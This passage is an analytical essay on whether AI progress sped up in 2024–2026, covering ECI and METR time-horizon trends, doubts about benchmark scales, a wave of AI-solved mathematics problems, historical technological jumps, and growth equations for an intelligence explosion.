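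These rates are easier to compare as the time that a fixed gain takes.

| Gain | At the older pace | At the newer pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ECI points, earlier estimate | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10 ECI points, September 2026 estimate | 20 months | 9 months |
| Time horizon from 1 hour to 8 hours | 21 months | 12 months |

The two measures agree quite well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, which matches the rate on METR's tasks. This agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, since both measures depend heavily on coding.

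The two estimates seem to disagree about when the change happened, because April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model. Most of that gap may come from how the lines are drawn. When o1-mini appeared, the reasoning line was almost 5 points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A single line that bends cannot jump, so it has to steepen before then to reach the higher level in time. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the older one in about February 2024.

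A rough check using Epoch AI's table of scores suggests that the pace hasn't changed again since then. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year in both periods.

The same table seems to show a dramatic acceleration if different start and end dates are chosen. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the record rose by about 9 points a year. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose by about 21 points a year. But no model released from mid-June to mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5, so by the end of that period the record was 2 points below the trend line. Each recent score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so fast and slow periods of a few months are to be expected even if the underlying pace is constant.

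Frequent new records aren't evidence of a faster pace either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. Faster progress would shorten leads, but so would closer competition or smaller, more frequent upgrades.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI in November 2026. The September trend line reaches about 168 when extended to the middle of that month. The 90% range for a new record then is 164 to 174, so even a model 5 points above the line would not show that progress had sped up again.

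### Running out of long tasks

METR has had more trouble keeping its test hard enough for new models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Of the 228 tasks in the current version of the test, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the others are estimates.

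Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. The test had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

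Cotra, who works at METR, still took the result seriously. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours. By March she thought it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an early version reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR added the result on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran the successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its ability. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but without an upper limit they can't rule out a much larger one.

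For the autumn models, METR has relied more on judgement. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR based this assessment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic told it. This is useful evidence that models are still improving, but a qualitative assessment cannot show whether the doubling time is now three months or five.

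METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive, and Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon works well for very long ones. A month-long project is much easier to divide among several people than debugging one failed test, and may really be a collection of shorter tasks. If so, a model that can reliably do a week's work might be able to make progress on projects of any length, and its time horizon would jump without a matching jump in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long and difficult task.

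METR extended the test in November 2026. Its update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and that measuring them is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America, summarizing coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added far longer tasks as well as more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

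### Could the time-horizon trend be an artefact?

The human times involve a lot of guesswork, but this affects the trend less than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change how many months each doubling takes.

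An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Across 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

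Models crossed the easy stretch before GPT-5, whose horizon was already over two hours. Crossing it more recently could have produced a false acceleration. Instead, it would have made earlier progress look faster than it was, so correcting for it should make the later speed-up larger.

### What caused the speed-up?

Progress sped up in 2024, too early for research done by AI to have been the cause. Even in March 2026, Anthropic put the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision at just 1%. The obvious candidate is the change in training that produced reasoning models.

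Epoch AI points out that several changes happened within a few months of one another. Companies used more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models also began to write out their reasoning and to use much more computing power while answering. These changes overlap too much to separate their effects using benchmark results.

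Some of the resulting speedup may be temporary, because a method that starts with little computing power can improve models very quickly for a while, until its share can't grow much further. Suppose a company starts by using 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the rest of training, then increases the amount for reinforcement learning tenfold each year while the rest stays the same. After two years the two amounts are equal. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

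If that is what happened, progress should eventually slow towards the older pace. It had not done so by June 2026, when the ECI was still rising as fast as in the first year of reasoning models. That is a fairly good sign that the new trend will last, but the data cover less than two years. The lull of the following summer was too short to be evidence that the trend won't last.

The excitement of early 2026, when Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview appeared in quick succession, needs a different explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, while outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost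 users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large, and no company can make a size increase that large every few months.

The public scores support the idea that Anthropic was catching up. After OpenAI released o1-mini, no Anthropic model held the overall ECI record until Fable 5 in June 2026, and Fable 5 led by less than a point. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Fable 5, Anthropic's best score rose by about 23 points a year, compared with about 17 for the best score from any company. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by closing the gap. Anthropic's catch-up explains little of the change in 2024, however, because most of the record-setting models since then have been OpenAI's.

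Catch-up also becomes a weaker explanation the longer Anthropic's faster pace lasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential company information. It concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

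### Is this the middle of an S-curve?

Many technologies improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as they approach a limit. If AI does the same, the speed-up is real but a slowdown will follow. METR considered fitting an S-curve to its time horizons but decided against it because it has seen no sign of the exponential growth slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of the limit.

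If the horizon is following an S-curve, the slowdown will be hard to detect until late. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. Suppose the horizon originally doubled every four months and is now 16 hours, and the limit is 160 hours. Growth would now be 10% slower than at the start, so the horizon would double about every four and a half months. Nobody could detect that change with confidence intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. METR's data therefore can't exclude a limit only three or four doublings away.

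But a single logistic curve cannot explain what happened to the time horizon in 2024. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is highest at the beginning and only ever falls, whereas the horizon began doubling faster. It would take at least two S-curves, with reasoning models starting a new one before the old one had flattened out. That is very close to the explanation in terms of a one-off gain, and it leaves open whether a third will follow. (The ECI is different, because it is not a quantity that grows by a percentage. The first half of an S-curve could look like its record so far.)

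### Faster at what?

The three measures that show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked especially hard on these two fields, and a computer can often check whether an answer in them is right, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks where answers can't be checked like this.

WeirdML, the exception, is also a coding test with automatic marking. Its results are a reason to doubt that the speed-up covers all coding, but they tell us very little about work outside coding. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML did not speed up because companies haven't trained models to work with so few attempts and no tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is not much for detecting a change.

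Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These results show how good the models are now, and models that perform poorly now could be improving slowly or quickly. In earlier work on other kinds of task, METR found similar exponential trends that started from very different levels.

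The most direct evidence on the rate of progress in real work comes from inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks with METR time horizons estimated from ECI scores. For the best models of September 2026, the estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes for its own work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the ECI conversion predicts.

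The gap is too large to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary research. The finding about growth is weaker because it covers four months and depends on the 80% threshold. If more than a fifth of real assignments fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information, a model's success rate will stay below 80% even on short ones. The model could then get much better at long tasks while its measured 80% horizon hardly changed.

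## Have abilities jumped, or do they only seem to?

In July 2025, the best AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the ECI showed no break in its trend, at least up to the summer of 2026. Either the index failed to capture a jump in ability, or models improved steadily and began to achieve things that look like the result of a jump.

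A jump, unlike a steeper trend, brings a lot of progress at once. One way to measure it is to estimate how many years the same progress would have taken at the old pace.

### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, applies this test to the history of technology. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the new record came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to count as a departure from it.

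Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 15 had at least one large jump, and 12 (32%) had a large jump that clearly broke with the trend. This is an upper bound on how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. The trends also cover long periods, and only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. So big jumps happen, but a claim that one is happening this year needs strong evidence.

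Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

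Progress after a jump varies a lot. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity (carrying electricity without resistance) by about 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then kept rising much faster than before. The Egyptian pyramids were far taller than any earlier structure, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the program that started the deep learning boom, won a major competition in 2012. But ten years is a high threshold in a field that moves this fast. Even the biggest break in the ECI's record, a nine-month gain with o1-mini, would not count as a jump.

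### A third of the famous problems in six months

Mathematics in 2026 does meet the ten-year bar. Damon Binder, who researches AI risk at Coefficient Giving, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked up when each was solved (djbinder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

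Those 32 are more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, so half a year brought over 34 years' worth of results. Binder's own estimate is about 25 years, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). An older AI Impacts study, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that mathematicians resolve half of them within a century. At that rate, resolving 32 problems out of 100 would take about 56 years. All three figures would make the wave a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale.

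It could also be the start of a much steeper trend, but six months is too short to tell. Either way, the pace can't last long, because at 32 problems every six months the list would run out in about a year.

Binder's ranking measures how famous a problem is, not how hard or important it is, and the count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as any other entry. But the wave also shows up in a very different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which has language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including apparent proofs for 90 of those 500, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

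Binder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%.

A more serious limitation is that the count leaves out the problems AI tried and failed to solve. Willison (2026) complained about this in August, when OpenAI published ten results that had cost less than $2,000 each without saying how many other problems it had spent the money on. In October, OpenAI did report that it had given its model about 4,000 problems. It published 372 of them and said the model had fully solved 63% of those, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried. That is still astonishing, but part of the leap came from the number of attempts,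 since no group of mathematicians has ever worked on 4,000 major problems at once.

Companies have also put enormous effort into single problems. Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce a singularity. But effort on that scale doesn't explain the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, far too little to run thousands of agents.

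Because attempts are cheap, many more people can also make them. Techno | Phil | oSoph reports that volunteers and their AI agents solved two thousand smaller problems in a few weeks through a website called Left to Solve. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), an article on whether the singularity has arrived, mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial conjectures with a system running from her laptop.

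### How a steady rise can produce a leap

A model slightly worse than the best mathematicians may solve no open problems, however quickly it is improving, because people have already solved everything within its reach.

Suppose people have solved every problem with a difficulty below 120, and 100 harder ones remain. Of these, 60 have difficulties between 120 and 130, 25 between 130 and 140, 10 between 140 and 150, and 5 above 150. An AI system solves every problem up to its ability, which rises by 10 points a year.

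| Year | Ability | Open problems solved that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 130 | 60 |
| 5 | 140 | 25 |
| 6 | 150 | 10 |

Someone who saw only the last column would report a large jump in year 4 and a slump in year 5, although ability rose by the same amount every year. The jump comes from how the problems are distributed by difficulty. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that many open problems are only a little too hard for people, because mathematicians tend to pose questions they hope somebody can answer.

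Something similar happened with transatlantic travel. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, two pilots made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace explains that the speed and range of aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903, but their speed could not count towards the record until they could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean.

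Proofs have another threshold, because a single bad step can ruin one. If a model gets each step of a 50-step proof right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the proof about once in 200 attempts. Its success rate rises to 8% if it gets each step right 95% of the time, 36% at 98%, and 61% at 99%. This is only a sketch, since real models can check and repair their work, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can make long proofs possible.

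AI researchers had already argued about this effect in much weaker models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, which small language models almost entirely lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often produced the apparent jump. Scores leap when a sum earns credit only if every digit is right, but the same models improve smoothly when nearly correct answers earn partial credit.

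All-or-nothing scoring explained many of the sudden gains but probably not all of them. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. In mathematics, "mirage" would be the wrong word for gains that appear only under all-or-nothing scoring, because a theorem with one gap in its proof is still unproved.

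The order in which AI solved problems in 2026 fits the threshold explanation fairly well. The mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, took olympiad gold as a good baseline for what frontier models could do. AI then solved some of the Erdős problems, hundreds of often obscure questions left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) traced AI's greatest mathematical successes to these problems, which were already within reach of people. Quanta also reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved on the list between January 2024 and August 2025, though some of the solutions were years old.

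More prominent problems followed. In May, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem from 1946, and within a week people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. One new idea can resolve several problems, which makes the count even more uneven. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The October release came next, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November.

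Some of the October proofs also used known methods in unexpected places. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model that can draw on every field's tricks could find many such connections once it became reliable enough to work them out in full, without a sudden gain in insight.

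Other evidence suggests that abilities did jump. In the same collection, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction", and Leech and colleagues considered at least three of them worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Going from the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis in six months is hard to explain by slow, even progress. The companies also used internal models for many of these results, so a jump in those models may not appear in public scores. When OpenAI announced its ten results with an early version of Astra, thezvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody outside the company knew how much better the model was at mathematics than earlier ones.

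Thresholds and a huge number of attempts probably explain most of the wave, but a real jump in mathematical ability may have added to it. Even such a jump would be weak evidence of a takeoff unless the results helped improve AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) praised the clever new ideas in the October papers and expected some to become useful eventually, but knew of no direct practical applications yet.

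### Equal steps on what scale?

The invented table assumes that going from 110 to 120 is as big an improvement as going from 120 to 130. Nobody knows how to check this for real AI models. Test scores are good for telling which of two models is better, but not how much better. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it doesn't follow that the first pupil is 50% better.

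Time horizons are measured in a real unit, hours, but hours may not be a natural unit of ability. If ability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. If each doubling counts as an equal step instead, Opus 4.6 represents about five months of progress in two and a half months, which is impressive but much less strange.

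A good argument for counting doublings is that the time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder for them. An adult may recall seven times eight in a second, while a child who hasn't learned the tables may need a minute to work it out, but few would conclude that the adult is sixty times better at mathematics. Exponential growth in hours may therefore partly reflect how people slow down on hard tasks. But employers pay for work by the hour, so hours may be the better unit for economic questions.

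The ECI has the same problem in a less obvious form. Its equal steps depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them.

This casts some doubt on the speed-up of 2024. Many of the benchmarks introduced around then test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at. If these newer tests separate models more sharply than the fitted curves allow for, progress will seem to speed up when models reach them. METR's test could have a similar flaw, because it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. The two measures would then agree partly because they share an error. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but it is a reason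 not to treat the two measures as independent confirmation.

Even when the unit is clear, the size of a jump depends on which trend you expected. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace finds that it came about 400 years early compared with a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic trend then broke down completely, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

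Progress in computer chess can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that papers often describe it as linear because Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen fairly steadily. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. A gain of about 120 points doubles a player's odds against a given opponent, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds, and both descriptions are correct.

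Growth that is faster than exponential can disappear in the same way. If an invented score above 1 is squared every year, taking its base-2 logarithm twice gives a number that rises by just 1 each year.

| Year | Score | Logarithm | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |

The score grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the last column rises by one point a year. All three measure the same progress, so a claim that AI is improving faster than exponentially means little unless there is a reason to prefer one scale.

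A true singularity is much harder to remove by changing the measure. Suppose a score doubles after one year, again after half a year, again after a quarter, and so on. It would double infinitely many times within two years. Taking the logarithm turns each doubling into an equal step, but there are still infinitely many steps in those two years. Ord shows that two measures always agree on whether there is a singularity if each grows without limit whenever the other does.

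Some measures fail that condition. Suppose a model fails on 10% of its tasks this year, 8% next year, then 6%, 4%, 2% and finally none. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and then becomes infinite, even though the model has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from the choice of measure. He thinks the time horizon is somewhat similar. If it became infinite, the model would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still be unable, for example, to keep learning as it worked.

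Some comparisons of speed don't need a scale of ability. If one company takes two years to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another takes one year, the second was faster on any scale. But the frontier makes each advance only once, so this method can't show that the frontier has sped up. Showing that requires a unit that matters for its own sake, such as money or researchers' time, or direct evidence about what is driving the progress.

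## What kind of growth would end in a singularity?

To reach infinity at a finite date, a quantity has to speed up its own growth strongly enough. Models of an intelligence explosion often describe this with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is some measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, progress doesn't depend on how good AI already is, and A rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it rises, so A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If p is more than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate rises along with A.

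Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Years | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 16 | |
| 1.9 | 6.69 | 400 | |
| 2 | 7.39 | infinite | |

In the first column, A equals e^t, which is finite at every date. In the second, it equals 4/(2 − t)², which becomes infinite at t = 2. In the third, it equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The second and third columns show hyperbolic growth. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, as hyperbolic growth always does.

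*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives a general formula for the date of the singularity when the exponent p is above 1. With the starting values used here, the singularity comes after 1/(p − 1) years, so an exponent of 1.1 leads to one in ten years and an exponent of 1.01 in a hundred.

In theory, growth ends in a singularity whenever p is above 1, but that border is very hard to see in data. After five years, the curve with p = 1.01 is only 14% above the exponential (p = 1), which never reaches a singularity. Existing measures of AI are much too rough to tell the two curves apart.

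### What the infinity is for

Toby Ord, who examines this mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A actually to become infinite. The equation leaves out whatever will eventually stop the growth, such as limits on how efficient software can become on a given chip, the physical limits of chips, and the lack of training data for some skills. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who built one of the first models of this kind, wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that infinities in science usually mean the equations break down near that point.

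An equation can be very useful before it breaks down. In the column for p = 2, A reaches 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the year. If growth followed the curve up to 1,000 and then stopped, the equation would have predicted a thousandfold rise correctly and been wrong only for the last nine hours. Real growth would probably start to slow well before it reached its limit, but the equation could still describe much of the rise. Ord thinks a hyperbola is a good model if it predicts a large part of the rise better than an exponential does and also explains why the rise is so fast.

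Some factor missing from the equation must therefore come to control growth by the date when the equation reaches infinity.

### How AI researchers could push p above 1

The equation by itself gives no reason to expect any particular p. For that, most recent models borrow from the economist Charles Jones. Many theories of growth in the early 1990s implied that more research should make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this and proposed a different law for the production of ideas. It can be written as

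dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The other two letters are brakes.

The first brake, λ, represents duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating.

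The second brake, β, represents ideas getting harder to find. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) illustrates it with computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That corresponds to a β of about 0.2. For the productivity of the whole American economy, β is about 3 if λ is 1.

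With β at 0.2, the percentage growth rate that a fixed team of researchers can achieve halves once their technology is 32 times better, whereas with β at 3 it falls by seven-eighths each time the technology gets twice as good.

When the number of researchers is fixed, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1. Technology can then keep improving forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Growth in technology has stayed roughly exponential only because the number of researchers has kept rising, and Jones traces the long-run rise to population growth. Better technology does not by itself increase the number of researchers, at least not quickly.

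AI could change this, because better software makes more researchers almost immediately. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI can do research as well as people can. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research workforce is therefore

L = C × A

where C is the computing power that a company gives to research. Putting this into Jones's law gives

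dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation at the start of the section, with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. With a fixed team of people, p is 0.5 and the percentage growth rate falls steadily. With AI researchers, p is 1.5, the value in the column that reached infinity in two years. If β were 3, as in the economy as a whole, p would be −1 and progress would slow down even with AI researchers.

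This derivation assumes that AI does all the research. It also describes AI researchers growing in number without becoming smarter, which is why Ord prefers to call it a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that would help more.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

When p is the only thing that can vary, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord's paper of August 2026 shows that this is a side effect of choosing a power of A. For example, suppose that

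dA/dt = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so A overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite, even after a million years. If A starts at 2.7, it reaches about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three.

The time A needs for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by A's speed of growth at that point. If these times add up to a finite total as A grows from its starting level to infinity, there is a singularity. The total is finite with A² on the right-hand side, because the later gains come so quickly, but it has no limit with A × log A.

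A law of this kind could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slightly as A grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ray Kurzweil found such a law more plausible than one with a power above 1. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

This is a minor point unless the model includes the time the loop takes, which makes the gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth much wider. Without that delay, the gap is so narrow that even slight duplication of effort could push growth at a rate of A × log A out of it.

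### The loop takes time

The equations so far assume that every tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next one. But a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help build its successor.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume jumps at that interval. The interval is short enough that a smooth curve describes the squeal well enough. In AI research, one trip round the loop can take months or years. Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time, a term from population biology.

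This changes the p = 2 column. Suppose A still gains A² in each round, but a round takes a year and the whole gain arrives at the end. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442, rather than becoming infinite after one year. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds have passed, each adding a finite amount. The same holds for any rule that gives a finite gain in each round, however large.

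If the generation time shrinks, however, a singularity becomes possible again. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains they bring. According to Ord's theorem, there is a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

For a singularity, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must carry A past every finite level. If only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never exceeds some finite limit. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before then.

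To meet the first condition, the rounds must shorten quickly enough that their total time stays finite. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass ten years. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into less than 20 months.

The size of the gains hardly matters by comparison, as two extreme examples from Ord's paper show. In one loop, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, round n takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, which comes after about 101 years. Yet if both loops start with A at 1, then after four rounds, or a little over two years, A is about 3 in the second loop and a 620-digit number in the first.

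The first loop is more worrying for anyone concerned about sudden change, so the lack of a singularity is not reassuring. Ord makes the same point with a simpler example. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

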